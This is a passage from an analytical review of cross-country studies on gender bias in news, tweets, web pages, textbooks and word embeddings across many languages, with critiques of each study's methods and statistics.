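Some of the numbers in the table are very small, so the exact results would change with another day's news. Whether to adjust for topic mix at all is also debatable, because a newspaper that chooses between covering women's sport and filling its pages with men's football is making a choice about women. But the overall figure of 40% is a poor guide to whether American journalists include more women when they write about politics, the economy or crime.

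### The roles women appear in

Women were 73% of the people whom legacy news media identified only as homemakers or parents. In that coverage, they were 32% of doctors and other health specialists, 30% of academics and teachers, 25% of lawyers and judges, 21% of businesspeople, 19% of politicians in government, 13% of athletes and coaches, and 9% of police, soldiers and firefighters.

The homemaker figure is women's share of the people shown as homemakers, so it doesn't measure how often the news showed women that way. The most common occupation for women in the news was politician, as it was for men. Stories mentioned the family status of 16% of the women and 5% of the men, and portrayed 10% of the women and 5% of the men as victims.

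The roles people have in a story are just as uneven. Women were 45% of the people who voiced ordinary people's opinions and 42% of those who spoke from personal experience, but 23% of both experts and spokespersons. Women's share of experts in legacy media has risen slowly from 17% in 2005.

An embedding trained on such text would probably place "home" and "husband" nearer to words for women and "general" or "chief executive" nearer to words for men. As with the American labour figures that Caliskan and colleagues used, part of this pattern accurately reflects who does which job. But Macharia and colleagues argue that the news still underrepresents women compared with reality. They cite an International Bar Association survey in 11 countries, in which women were 47% of lawyers and 38% of senior lawyers. Women were 25% of the legal professionals in the news.

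This is decent evidence of a gap, but its size is uncertain. The news figure comes from 94 countries and includes judges and magistrates. Journalists also tend to call senior people, so 38% is the fairer comparison. The comparison for teachers is weaker because women are 94% of pre-primary teachers but 43% of those in universities and colleges, and the news category combines teachers with academic experts, who are more likely to be quoted.

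### An index of equality, and a claim about reality

The project compares countries with a single number, the Gender Equality in the News Media Index, which the researchers Djerf-Pierre and Edström developed from the project's earlier rounds. The index is the percentage of women minus the percentage of men, averaged over six groups: all people in the news, reporters, people in economic news, people in political news, spokespersons and experts. A score of 0 means equality, −100 means only men and +100 only women.

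In Peru's legacy media, for example, the six gaps, in the same order, are −40, −12, −22, −37, −57 and −77, and average about −41. Peru's published score, which includes news websites, is −40.3. Chile scored −39.8, the United States −31.6, Mexico −27.6, Sweden −20.8 and Pakistan −83.4.

The average counts all six gaps equally, however few people each one covers. Peru's gap for economic news in legacy media is based on 18 people. If one of the men were replaced by a woman, that gap would change by 11 points and the average by almost 2.

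Macharia and colleagues then compared the index with the United Nations Development Programme's Gender Social Norms Index, which measures people's attitudes to women in politics, education and work, and to women's physical integrity. From the second index, they used the share of each country's population with at least two biases against women. Countries where fewer people have such biases tend to have more equal news, with exceptions such as Trinidad and Tobago, which had one of the best news scores (−6.5) although half its population holds two or more biases.

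Social norms accounted for about 30% of the variation in news equality between countries. Results were similar with other measures of gender equality, such as the UN's Gender Inequality Index, and 65% to 75% of the variation remained unexplained. The report's key findings restate this result as 65% to 75% of media gender inequality that "cannot be explained by reality", under the heading that inequality in the news is "much more acute than in the lived experience".

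The statistics don't support that claim, because they measure differences between countries, not how unequal the news is. Suppose women hold 30%, 40% and 50% of public positions in three countries, and are 10%, 20% and 30% of the people in the news there. Their share of the news is always exactly 20 points lower than their share of positions, so the positions explain all of the variation between countries. The unexplained part is 0%, even though the news badly underrepresents women in all three countries.

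Most of the variation between countries could be unexplained even if the news were no less equal than reality. Women's share in the news could match their share of public positions on average, while each country's figure varied randomly because it came from one day.

Some scores certainly do bounce between rounds. Jordan's went from −50 to −20 between 2020 and 2025, Guyana's from −83 to −23 and Mexico's from −48 to −28, while Portugal's fell from −29 to −49 and Tanzania's from −41 to −62. Worldwide, women's share of people in legacy media rose by one point in those years. Across the 75 countries and territories with a score in both rounds, the 2020 score leaves a little over 60% of the variation in the 2025 score unexplained. Some of this must be real change, and some may come from differences between the rounds. But when even a country's earlier score is such a poor predictor, it is no surprise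 that a survey of social attitudes leaves 70% of the variation unexplained.

The word "reality" is also a problem. The Social Norms Index measures beliefs, and the Gender Inequality Index covers reproductive health, empowerment and work. Neither measures the share of women among a country's ministers, generals, company heads and star athletes, the people the news mostly covers.

Across countries, the data support only a moderate relation between equality in the news and gender equality in society. A good part of the differences in the news has other causes, including chance and the mix of topics. Only direct comparisons, like the one for lawyers, can show that women appear less in the news than in real life.

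### Newspapers that disagree within one country

Counting by hand covers a few hundred stories per country. Programs can process millions, and two studies have used them on several decades of a single country's newspapers.

In *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990*, Wevers (2019) studied six national newspapers. He trained a separate word2vec embedding for each newspaper in each decade, 24 in all. Like Ferrer and colleagues, he scored words by whether they lay closer to an average male or an average female vector, and he included popular first names in both averages. The words included about 12,500 job titles, lists of emotion words, and words for subjects such as money, music and sexuality. He then fitted a line through the four decades to see which way each group of words was moving.

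Most of the shifts were small for the six newspapers combined, partly because individual newspapers moved in opposite directions and their changes cancelled out.

| Newspaper | Background | Main direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| NRC Handelsblad | liberal | 92% of word groups toward men |
| Telegraaf | neutral to conservative | 84% toward men |
| Parool | liberal | 80% toward men |
| Trouw | Protestant | 72% toward women |
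| Het Vrije Volk | social-democratic | 72% toward women |
| Volkskrant | Catholic | most groups stable; 9 of the 11 that changed moved toward women |

A shift "toward women" means only that the words came to lie closer to words for women, which isn't necessarily good for women. The clearest shift toward women shared by all six newspapers was in words about sexuality, while words about money shifted toward men in all six.

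This result matters for any comparison between countries, because a researcher who studied only NRC Handelsblad would have concluded that Dutch newspapers increasingly associated most subjects with men, while one who studied only Trouw would have concluded the opposite.

The choice of words can also reverse a result. Over the same four decades, job titles moved slightly toward women, while a list of general words about work moved about as far toward men. Wevers suggests that job titles became more closely related to women while the notion of working did not. That is possible, but the shifts are so small that the choice of words in each list could explain the difference. Women's employment in the Netherlands rose from 27.5% to almost 35% in this period, so one might have expected both lists to move further toward women.

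Wevers did not test whether the newspapers changed differently because they covered different topics. If a newspaper expanded its business pages, many word groups would probably become more closely associated with men in its text, whatever its politics. The quality of the scanned text also varied, and the vocabulary of some newspapers roughly doubled, although he found the embeddings stable enough to compare.

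The second study, *taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025), covers a single newspaper over a longer period. It collects more than 1.8 million articles published between 1980 and 2024 by taz, a left-leaning daily in Berlin. A program finds the people named in each article, groups mentions of the same person and links them to pronouns. It then counts each person as a woman or a man according to their main pronoun, "she" or "he". Men outnumbered women throughout the four decades, but coverage has become more balanced in recent years.

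Taz has a progressive reputation, and Urchs and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other German media. The Dutch results suggest this caution is justified. The monitoring project's 2025 tables don't include Germany, so they can't show whether the findings hold more widely there.

### Why these measures can't be ranked

The three methods measure different things, so their results can't show whether Dutch, German or Peruvian newspapers are the most biased. A made-up news item illustrates the difference: "Minister Anna Visser visited the farmer Jan de Boer. She promised new subsidies."

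A volunteer for the monitoring project would count one woman and one man, a politician and a farmer. The program used on taz only includes people it can link to a pronoun, so it would count Anna Visser and drop Jan de Boer, making women 100% of the people in this item. The embedding method would move the vector for "subsidies" slightly closer to the one for "she", without counting people.

The pronoun rule could distort the totals in either direction. Journalists often name someone once and don't mention them again, as in a list of goalscorers, and the taz figures leave these people out. If most of them are men, the figures make the newspaper look more balanced than it is.

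The two studies also use different scales. In the monitoring project, 50% means as many women as men. Wevers centred and standardised his scores, so zero is the average score of the words he measured, not a neutral point between women and men. A score of 0.2 in one Dutch newspaper can be compared with 0.1 in another from the same analysis, but not with a percentage from Peru or even a WEAT score from a different embedding.

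A fair comparison between countries would apply one measure to several newspapers in each country, over the same years, and adjust for differences in topic. The monitoring project covers many countries, but its teams coded only about 320 stories per country on average. The automated studies analyze more text, but each covers only one country.

Collecting articles from more newspapers is partly a legal and financial problem. Urchs and colleagues used taz because no other German newspaper gave them free access to its archive. Other newspapers would have charged licence fees, and the team could not have published the articles for other researchers to study. Tweets and web pages are easier to collect from many countries.

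## English-language text from different countries

People in almost every country write some English, so researchers can score text from many countries with one set of word lists. They don't have to translate the lists or separate grammatical gender from stereotypes.

Even in a shared language, a word can have different meanings in different countries. A "minister" is usually a politician in India and often a member of the clergy in the United States, so the same word list can measure slightly different things. And in a country where most people speak another language, those who write in English are rarely typical of the population. Three studies have compared English-language text from different countries, using tweets, web pages and school textbooks, but none used news.

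### Tweets from 99 countries

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), from the American company SIFT, tested whether the gender associations in a country's tweets correlate with gender inequality there. They collected public English tweets from 100 days of 2018, sorted them by location, and trained a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The UK supplied 122 million tweets, of which they used a sample of 10 million, and Mauritius supplied 98,000. The paper was not posted to the preprint site arXiv until January 2026.

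Their measure is called axis projection. Let $f$ be the average vector of the female words, $m$ the average vector of the male words, and $W$ a list of words on one theme, such as government. The score of the theme is

$$\text{mean}_{w \in W}\left( w \cdot \frac{f - m}{|f - m|} \right)$$

Subtracting $m$ from $f$ gives a vector that points from the male words toward the female words, and dividing it by its length scales it to length 1. The dot product measures how far each word's vector extends in that direction. In an invented example, $m$ is (4, 1) and $f$ is (1, 5). The difference is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (−0.6, 0.8). If "minister" is (2, 1), its score is 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4. If "parliament" is (1, 1), its score is 0.2. The theme's score is their average, −0.1, which is a slight lean toward men. A positive score means a lean toward women, the reverse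 of the WEAT scores described earlier.

Separately trained embeddings have unrelated coordinates, so the first number in a vector from Kenyan text does not correspond to the first number in one from Irish text. Axis projection avoids this problem because it only compares words within the same embedding.

Unlike WEAT, it doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so faint associations get lower scores than strong ones. It also doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector, so that length affects the score. If "minister" were (4, 2), it would point the same way as before but score −0.8. Word2vec starts from small random numbers and adjusts a rare word only a few times, so the word's vector tends to stay short. A country with few tweets could therefore score closer to zero for technical reasons, unless Friedman and colleagues first scaled all vectors to the same length, which they don't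 mention doing.

They compared the scores with 18 statistics from the World Economic Forum's 2018 index of gender gaps, in which a higher number means a smaller gap. The results are given as R squared, the share of the variation between countries in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other explains. A minus sign means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.

| Word set | Overall gap | Politics | Economy | Education | Health |
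|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | .30 | .28 | .10 | .03 | .03 |
| Workplace | .17 | .10 | .13 | .10 | .08 |
| Childcare | −.01 | .04 | −.02 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Community | −.20 | −.03 | −.33 | −.19 | −.02 |
| Strongest of four random sets | .03 | .07 | −.07 | −.04 | .09 |

Government words leaned more toward women in countries with smaller gender gaps. An R squared of .30 corresponds to a correlation of about .55. That is roughly as strong as the relation between equality in the news and social norms in the Global Media Monitoring Project. No random word set exceeded .09 for any of the 18 statistics.

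This result may have little to do with stereotypes. Britain and New Zealand both had female prime ministers in 2018, so tweets from there would put "she" near "minister" and "parliament" whatever the people writing them believed about women. As with Caliskan and colleagues' occupation words, the embeddings may largely reflect who holds the jobs. Childcare words, which are closer to a traditional stereotype, had almost no relation to the overall gap.

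The strongest relation in the American data is even harder to interpret. In states where words such as "dangerous", "toxic" and "scary" leaned more toward women, women earned less compared with men (R squared .51). Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is under threat, but the same pattern could arise if women in those states tweet more about being threatened. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings*, that they can't tell whether the women are threatened or threatening.

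The follow-up also lists the individual words whose association with women correlated most strongly with equal pay. They include "gold", "slam", "tackle" and "played", which suggests that people in some states simply tweeted more about women's sport.

### Luck, selection and who tweets

Friedman and colleagues' international table compares nine word sets (one of them just the word "pretty") with 18 statistics, giving 162 results. Even if none of the word sets were related to any of the statistics, about eight results would pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 99 countries, that test requires an R squared of only about .04, so many of the small numbers in the table mean little. Two unrelated quantities would reach the R squared of .30 less than once in a million tries. The true odds are less extreme because neighbouring countries resemble each other, but chance is still not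 a plausible explanation for that result.

The way the words were chosen is a more serious problem. For each pairing of a theme and a statistic, a program picked the theme's words that best fit the statistic in 20% of the countries. It then calculated R squared for all the countries, including that 20%, and averaged five such rounds. The American results give some idea of how much this can inflate R squared. When the program picked words using all the states instead of 20% of them, R squared rose from .51 to .61 for threat words and pay, and from .42 to .49 for crime words and women's share of state legislators. The inflation from using 20% is presumably smaller, but a clean test would have calculated R squared only for the other 80%.

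The researchers also chose their embedding program by its results. For the relation between threat words and pay, the version of word2vec they adopted gave .61, while three alternatives gave between .30 and .38. The relation appeared with all four, but the published figures come from the one where it looked strongest.

The random word sets are a weaker control than they seem. When people in a country talk about a theme differently, the words on that theme tend to shift together, while the shifts of random words go in different directions and cancel out. Themed sets that should have no connection with women's status, such as weather or food, would have been a better comparison.

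The follow-up covers 143 countries and found a relation of .29 between political words and women's share of parliament, up from .16 in the first study. Using more tweets may have improved the measurement. Selecting the words using all the countries could also have raised the figure, and the follow-up doesn't mention limiting the selection to some of them. Its most useful addition is a comparison for 55 countries with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. In countries where childcare words leaned more toward women, more people agreed that men are better suited to business, politics and university. This is more direct evidence about stereotypes than women's share of parliament, but it comes from the same team, using the same method and tweets from the same year.

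Some of the corpora were probably too small for word embeddings. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, follow the advice that an embedding needs at least 1.5 million words. The tweets from Mauritius would have to average more than 15 words each to reach that total, and most tweets are shorter.

In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) compared the amount of text that countries produce with their populations. For Twitter, the correlation was .39, and it rose to .60 when they adjusted population for income per person. This suggests that Twitter users are wealthier than average, though collecting tweets around cities may have contributed to the result. English made up 37% of the Twitter text, including a good deal from countries where few people speak it as a first language. Many African countries produced more tweets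 than expected, and Dunn and Adams ask whether locals or visitors wrote them.

If visitors bring their own countries' associations, differences between countries shrink, and the true relation with the gender gap could be stronger than Friedman and colleagues found. But wealth and education affect who tweets in English, and both are related to gender gaps, so differences in who writes the tweets could produce part of the relation.

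The word "pretty" leaned more toward women in countries with larger gender gaps (R squared .19). In casual English, though, "pretty" often means "fairly", as in "pretty good". If people in some countries use it that way more often, its vector will lie further from "she" there, even if they think about women's looks the same way as people elsewhere.

### Web pages and each region's own topics

Web pages come from a different mix of countries than tweets. Dunn and Adams found almost no correlation (.05) between how much text a country contributed to the web and how much it contributed to Twitter, so a result from Twitter may not hold for the web.

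In *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025) used English web pages to question WEAT's standard themes. They argue that family and career may be the obvious contrast between women and men in the United States, but that other contrasts could matter more elsewhere. They took 94,000 texts from each of three countries in each of six regions, trained an embedding for each region, and began by running the standard tests. A positive score means that men are associated with the first theme in a pair.

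| Region | Countries | Career–family | Maths–arts | Science–arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria, Mali, Gabon | 1.798 | 1.429 | 1.247 |
| Asia | India, Singapore, Philippines | 1.508 | 1.187 | 0.330 |
| Europe | Ireland, UK, Spain | 1.610 | 0.334 | −0.655 |
| North America | Canada, US, Bermuda | 1.885 | 0.703 | 0.036 |
| South America | Chile, Colombia, Brazil | −0.574 | 0.532 | 0.912 |
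| Oceania | New Zealand, Palau, Vanuatu | 1.727 | 1.158 | 0.725 |

Taken at face value, African pages link men with science and European pages link women with it. It is hard to tell from the paper how much of this is chance. The paper reports a probability of 0.00001 for North America's science score of 0.036, but in WEAT's usual test, nearly half of all random splits of the words should produce a higher score than one so close to zero. With eight words on each list, that test also can't produce a probability below one in 12,870, or about 0.00008. The reported probabilities must come from some other calculation or be wrong.

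As a rough estimate, two lists of eight words that don't differ at all will typically score about 0.5 away from zero, and about one time in five they will score further from zero than Europe's −0.655. Africa's 1.247 is much less likely to be due to chance. So there is decent evidence that men are associated with science in the African sample, but only weak evidence that women are associated with science in the European one. South America's negative career score comes from the only one of the three tests that uses first names, and names like those in the original American test may be too rare on Chilean or Brazilian pages to score reliably.

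A bigger doubt is whether the corpus assigns pages to the right countries. It uses the ending of the web address, such as .in for India. Mali and Gabon are mainly French-speaking, yet they rank second and third in Africa for English pages. One likely reason is that in the 2010s anyone in the world could register a Malian or Gabonese address for free, which attracted spammers. Two thirds of the text labelled African may therefore have little to do with Africans. Colombia's .co has a similar problem, because companies everywhere use it as an alternative to .com.

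To find each region's own gendered topics, Borah and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They sorted texts into a female and a male group by counting words such as "wife" and "brother", and left out texts in which neither gender clearly dominated.
2. A program grouped texts with similar content into topics, and a language model gave each topic a name.
3. For each topic, they took the texts that mainly belonged to it and calculated how strongly those texts fitted the topic, on average, in the female and in the male group. The group with the higher average determined the topic's gender.
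4. They paired a female topic with a male one if the first was about as similar to "she" as the second was to "he".

Step 3 does not account for how many texts each group contributes. Suppose a topic has 90 male texts that fit it with an average probability of 0.6 and 10 female texts with an average of 0.7. The method labels it a female topic, even though 90% of its texts are mainly about men. This may be why "Life and legacy of Adolf Hitler" is among North America's female topics. Step 4 has a similar weakness, because it requires the two similarities to be equal but does not require them to be high.

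Some results were familiar, with family, cooking and dating female in several regions and politics, sport and religion male. Others varied by region, such as fashion, which was a female topic in Europe and North America but a male one in Africa. Borah and colleagues relate the African result to an association of men with shoes. The typical words of that topic include "nike", "air", "max", "soldes" (French for "sales") and "scarpe" (Italian for "shoes"). This looks like advertising from online shoe shops, which is weak evidence of how Africans see men.

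### How people and language models responded

Borah and colleagues then tested the topic pairs on people with a version of the Implicit Association Test. Volunteers pressed one key for women's faces and the female topic, and another for men's faces and the male topic. Then the topics switched keys. People who take longer after the switch probably associate the topics with the genders as they were first paired.

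In Africa, volunteers took 0.72 seconds longer when dating was paired with men and religion with women than when the pairing was reversed. The equivalent delay for family and career was 0.27 seconds. Three of the European topic pairs also produced longer delays than family and career. In North America two pairs did, but only by 0.03 seconds. South American volunteers showed almost no association of women with family and men with career, which is consistent with the negative score for the region's web pages.

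Each region had six volunteers except Oceania, which had none, and all of them were students or staff on a college campus. With so few people, one slow participant can change the order of the pairs, and a difference of 0.03 seconds is not meaningful. People who study or work on the same campus may also pick up some of the same associations there, wherever they come from.

The volunteers also responded to the topics' names, which don't always match the text. One of the two successful North American pairs was "Fashion and Style" with "Reproductive Health". The second topic's typical words are "download", "available", "pdf", "online" and "edition", which seem to come from pages offering electronic books. The volunteers' associations with reproductive health therefore can't confirm an association found in that text.

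In their last experiment, Borah and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to invent people interested in the topics. They counted a mismatch when the invented person's gender differed from the gender associated with the topic in a region's web text. North America had the fewest mismatches, while Africa and Oceania had the most. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models' biases are closest to those of well-represented regions such as North America and Europe.

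That would fit with transferred social bias, in which a model applies American associations to Africa. But if the African topics contain errors, for example because they come partly from spam, models would also disagree with them more often, no matter what they learned about Africa. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't test whether the models' choices for African topics match the genders of the same topics in American text. The models are also several generations old.

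### School textbooks from 34 countries

Textbooks have a clearer origin than tweets or web pages. Crawfurd and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, collected 1,255 English-language textbooks and other learning materials from 34 countries, totaling 37 million words. Most came from the websites of education ministries. In most of these countries the government supplies approved books to schools, so the text reflects official choices more than the language of the population.

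In the books Crawfurd and colleagues studied, words for men and boys appeared 178,142 times and words for women and girls 82,113 times, a female share of 32%. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 countries. The female share was lowest in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and South Sudan, even after the researchers adjusted for each book's subject, grade and length. The adjustment matters because country and subject, such as home economics or religion, each accounted for about 8% of the variation between books.

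To measure associations, they used WEAT's score for single words, with the sign reversed. Only ten countries had the recommended 1.5 million words, and no clear pattern emerged among those, so the main comparison is between groups of countries:

- In South Asia, words for achievement leaned more toward men than in the British, American and Australian books. Men also dominated in 14 of the 15 most common occupations, compared with nine in the three high-income countries.
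- In sub-Saharan Africa, words for the home leaned more toward women than in the high-income countries, but words for work leaned less toward men.
- Words for appearance leaned more toward women in both South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. "Beautiful" and "married", however, were slightly more typical of women in the high-income countries.

Home and appearance words were most strongly associated with women in the poorest countries. Achievement and work words were associated with men to a similar degree at most income levels, and least in the upper-middle-income group. These comparisons don't adjust for subject, so a region could score differently because it has more history books and fewer maths books.

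Countries with better legal rights for women had more women in their books. A score one standard deviation higher on any of three indices of women's rights and girls' education policy was associated with a female share about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Crawfurd and colleagues found no positive association with national income after controlling for these indices. When they analysed six measures of equality together, only equal enrolment in secondary school was still clearly associated with the female share. That analysis covered just 20 countries, and the measures overlap so much that the researchers could hardly separate them.

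### Where the three studies agree and conflict

The tweets and the textbooks both suggest that women have a larger or more powerful place in the text of countries where they have more power or rights. This agreement is more convincing than either result alone because the two studies use different writers and different measures. However, how often women appear in text and whether they appear near politics both partly depend on what women in a country actually do.

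The evidence on family and career conflicts. In the web pages, North America has the highest career–family score, above Africa and Asia. In the textbooks, home words are more strongly associated with women in sub-Saharan Africa than in the high-income countries. In the tweets, the gender association of childcare words is unrelated to the overall gender gap. Some of the conflict may arise because WEAT measures how cleanly career and family words separate, while the textbook measure captures how strong the associations are. It would also help to know how the African scores change without the pages from Mali and Gabon.

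The role of wealth is equally unclear. Textbooks from the poorest countries had the strongest stereotypes about home and appearance, but research on text in more than 70 languages found more stereotyping in richer countries.

Newspapers could differ from all three kinds of text. Some of the web pages seem to be news, since the North American topics include "Cape Cod news", but Borah and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. The relation between government words and women's political power is the finding most likely to hold in newspapers, because journalists write about the same ministers as people on Twitter. There is less reason to expect the findings on home and appearance to hold, because in the textbooks they depend on what education ministries choose to show children.

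## Text in more than 70 languages, compared by country wealth and individualism

Most of the world's newspapers and web pages are not in English. Researchers who compare languages can cover many more countries than the studies of English tweets, web pages and textbooks did, but they must translate their word lists and account for grammatical gender. One large study compared 25 languages and another compared more than 70. In both, text in the languages of richer countries associated men with careers and women with family more strongly. The text came from Wikipedia, film and television subtitles and web pages, not specifically from newspapers.

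### People's associations and their language's

A gender association in text is only indirect evidence of what people think. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, tested whether associations in text correlate with people's own associations. They measured the latter using the Implicit Association Test, the psychological test on which WEAT is modelled.

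In this version, participants press keys to sort men's names, women's names, career words and family words. The score is the difference between a person's reaction times when men's names share a key with career words and when they share one with family words, adjusted for how much that person's times vary overall.

Project Implicit, which runs the test online, supplied 657,335 results from 39 countries, about 83% of them from the United States. The average score was 0.38, where zero means no association. People in every country, on average, associated men with careers. Women had stronger associations than men (0.41 against 0.32).

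Lewis and Lupyan averaged each country's scores, after adjusting for age, gender and the order of the rounds, and compared the averages with WEAT scores for the country's most common language. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia text and 0.50 for subtitles, so people tended to share the associations in their language. With only 25 languages, though, the true correlation for Wikipedia could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.74.

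Participants were also asked directly how strongly they associated "career" and "family" with women or men. Their answers did not correlate reliably with the text (−0.08 for subtitles and 0.34 for Wikipedia). That is a serious gap if a stereotype is a belief people hold, although Lewis and Lupyan suggest the question may have been too coarse. They also acknowledge that critics doubt the test's reliability and its relation to behaviour. The test was in English everywhere, so in most countries it measured reactions to words in a foreign language.

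The correlation doesn't show whether people learn associations from language or write down the ones they already have. In *Language May Undermine Women in Science and Tech*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, Kish (2020) quotes Lupyan as saying that the results suggest a causal influence. The main support for this comes from job titles. Lewis and Lupyan translated 20 occupations into each language and counted how many had separate forms for women and men, like "waitress" and "waiter". Speakers of languages with more such pairs associated men with careers more strongly (a correlation of 0.57). Job titles change slowly, so they are less likely than the content of articles to simply reflect people's opinions.

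Speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender scored about the same as speakers of the 13 without it, although grammatical gender should matter if the forms of words shape stereotypes. The article also appears to mix up two results. According to the text, languages with more gendered job titles had stronger career–family associations, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.77, but the results table lists those figures under a different measure, how strongly the job titles themselves lean toward one gender. A correlation with that measure is unsurprising, since a gendered title such as "waitress" would be expected to lean toward women. For the career–family association, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with so few languages.

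Countries with older populations had stronger associations on the test (a correlation of 0.61), even after adjusting for the participants' own ages. Lewis and Lupyan speculate that young people in such countries hear and read more language from older people. But age explains little of the relation between text and test scores. Judging by the correlations Lewis and Lupyan report, adjusting for a country's median age lowers the Wikipedia figure from 0.48 to about 0.43.

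One of their experiments avoids translation by comparing British and American English. They trained embeddings on equally large samples of each and compared them with 27,045 results from 31 other association tests, on pairs such as money and love or urban and rural. Associations that were stronger in one country's text also tended to be stronger among its people. These tests had little to do with gender, but the result suggests that two countries' text can reflect differences between their people even when they share a language.

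Lewis and Lupyan also found that career–family associations were stronger in the languages of countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP), with a correlation of 0.58. This was a side result, based on 33 countries but at most 25 language scores, so some countries shared a score.

### Wealth, individualism and 63 countries

The French economist Clotilde Napp made this relation the main question of *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023). She used existing word embeddings trained on Wikipedia text in 82 languages and on text in 75 languages from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. She translated the usual WEAT word lists with Google Translate and measured three associations: men with careers and women with family, men with maths and women with the liberal arts, and men with science and women with the arts.

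Her score is the WEAT score without dividing by the spread. It is 0.042 for the United States, represented by all English web text, and −0.003, or practically zero, for Bangladesh, represented by Bengali web text.

In the English text, every career word except "business" was closer to the male words than to the female words, most of all "career" and "salary". Every family word except "relatives" was closer to the female words, and "wedding" and "children" had some of the strongest associations. In the Bengali text, the career and family words were both about equally close to the male and female words.

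To compare countries, Napp assigned each language to the country whose residents contribute most to that language's Wikipedia. She then related the scores to national income per person and to Hofstede's index of individualism, which rates how far a culture puts the individual before the group. The results below cover 63 countries and combine Wikipedia and web text. Each figure is how many standard deviations the association rises when individualism or income rises by one standard deviation.

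| Association | Individualism | National income |
|---|---|---|
| Men–career, women–family | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Men–maths, women–liberal arts | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Men–science, women–arts | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| All three combined | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Taken separately, individualism accounts for 44% of the variation in the combined score and income for 29%. When Napp put both into one analysis, only individualism was still clearly related to the scores. The results were similar with other measures of development, with GDP from 1960 and 1970, and with different word lists.

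The tests for the three associations use the same 16 gender words (eight male and eight female), and the maths and science tests also share seven of their eight arts words, so the three results are not independent confirmations. If "poetry" and "dance" lie unusually close to women's words in one language, the maths and science scores both go up.

In a further analysis, words for women were closer to family words and further from career words in more individualistic countries, while words for men hardly differed between countries. So a high score in a rich country mostly reflects how words for women are used in its text.

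Text from countries with more gender equality had stronger stereotypical associations. A rise of one standard deviation in the gender gap index went with a rise of 0.3 in the strength of these associations. The same rise in egalitarian opinions about politics, education or jobs went with a rise of between 0.52 and 0.62. Most of this relationship disappeared when Napp adjusted for income or individualism.

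### The gender equality paradox

Napp relates her result to a long dispute. The gender equality paradox is the finding that some differences between women and men are larger in richer and more equal countries. Women in Sweden, for example, are less likely to apply for engineering and technology courses than women in Algeria. There are several competing explanations:

- Women and men differ by nature, and people in rich, equal countries are freer to follow their inclinations.
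- Stereotypes are stronger in these countries and steer women and men toward different choices.
- Women and men choose differently for some other reason, and the text reflects what they do.
- A belief that the sexes are equal but different has replaced the older belief that men rank above women.

The last explanation, from sociology, would account for high scores in countries with egalitarian opinions. People there may reject the idea that men make better leaders but still think that women are naturally drawn to caring for others. Napp finds a related idea especially plausible. People may take women's staying at home as a sign of what women are like if women are free to choose it, but they need not do so where law and custom require it.

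Her data can't separate these explanations, because a correlation at one point in time fits all of them. To tell whether stereotypes come first, researchers would have to follow countries over time and see whether text changes before or after behaviour does.

The gender-equality paradox may be partly an artefact. Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) describes Berggren and Bergh's reanalysis of data on millions of people from over 130 countries. The relation between equality and gender differences in personality disappeared when they accounted for cultural similarities between countries and for how well the measures worked in each. For example, responses to the statement "I tend to vote for liberal politicians" reveal more about personality in the West than in a country with limited voting rights. When a test works badly, the measured differences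 between any two groups are smaller.

This objection also applies to Napp's word lists. American psychologists chose the words, which include "corporation", "executive", "Shakespeare" and "NASA". If "corporation" has little to do with working life in a country, the country's score may be low whatever people there think of women and careers. Napp's results held after she adjusted for continent and language family, which partly addresses cultural differences, but none of the checks she describes adjusts for how well the lists work in each language.

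Researchers at the University of Helsinki raise a statistical objection in *Refuting the gender-equality paradox*. In a well-known study of economic preferences, they found only three relations with equality: in more equal countries, men were less altruistic, and both women and men were more patient. Napp's main score, the difference between male and female words, could hide such changes within each gender, but her separate analysis of each gender's words avoids this.

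Other researchers still defend a version of the paradox. According to *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, sex differences in personality, negative emotions and some cognitive functions are larger where living conditions are better, but differences in mathematics and sexual behaviour are smaller. Economic measures such as GDP best predicted the size of these differences, which agrees with Napp's finding that wealth matters more than equality. The mathematics result does not fit easily with the idea that text simply reflects behaviour, because if text reflected how well girls and boys do in maths, the association of men with maths should be weaker in rich countries, but it is stronger. Text could still reflect who chooses to study the subject.

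### One language for many countries

Napp scores languages, which don't correspond exactly to countries. Her English score includes text from Britain, India and Nigeria as well as the United States. Spanish has one score for about twenty countries, so her method can't distinguish between Peru, Mexico and Chile, the countries in Florez's experiment.

Napp checked whether the way she matched languages to countries affected her results. In one version, she gave each language the average income and individualism of all the countries that contribute to it, weighted by their share. In another, she kept only languages for which one country supplies more than half the contributions. The results held in both versions, so poor matching probably didn't create the overall relation, but the English score still doesn't describe the United States alone. The contribution figures also come from Wikipedia,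 and a language's web pages may have a different mix of countries.

The combined scores from Wikipedia and the web had a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.66 for careers and family but only 0.42 for science and the arts, so a country's rank can depend heavily on which text one uses. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* (Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni, 2021), which used web embeddings from the same release, notes that their training text included Wikipedia. The correlation between Wikipedia and web pages alone may therefore be even lower.

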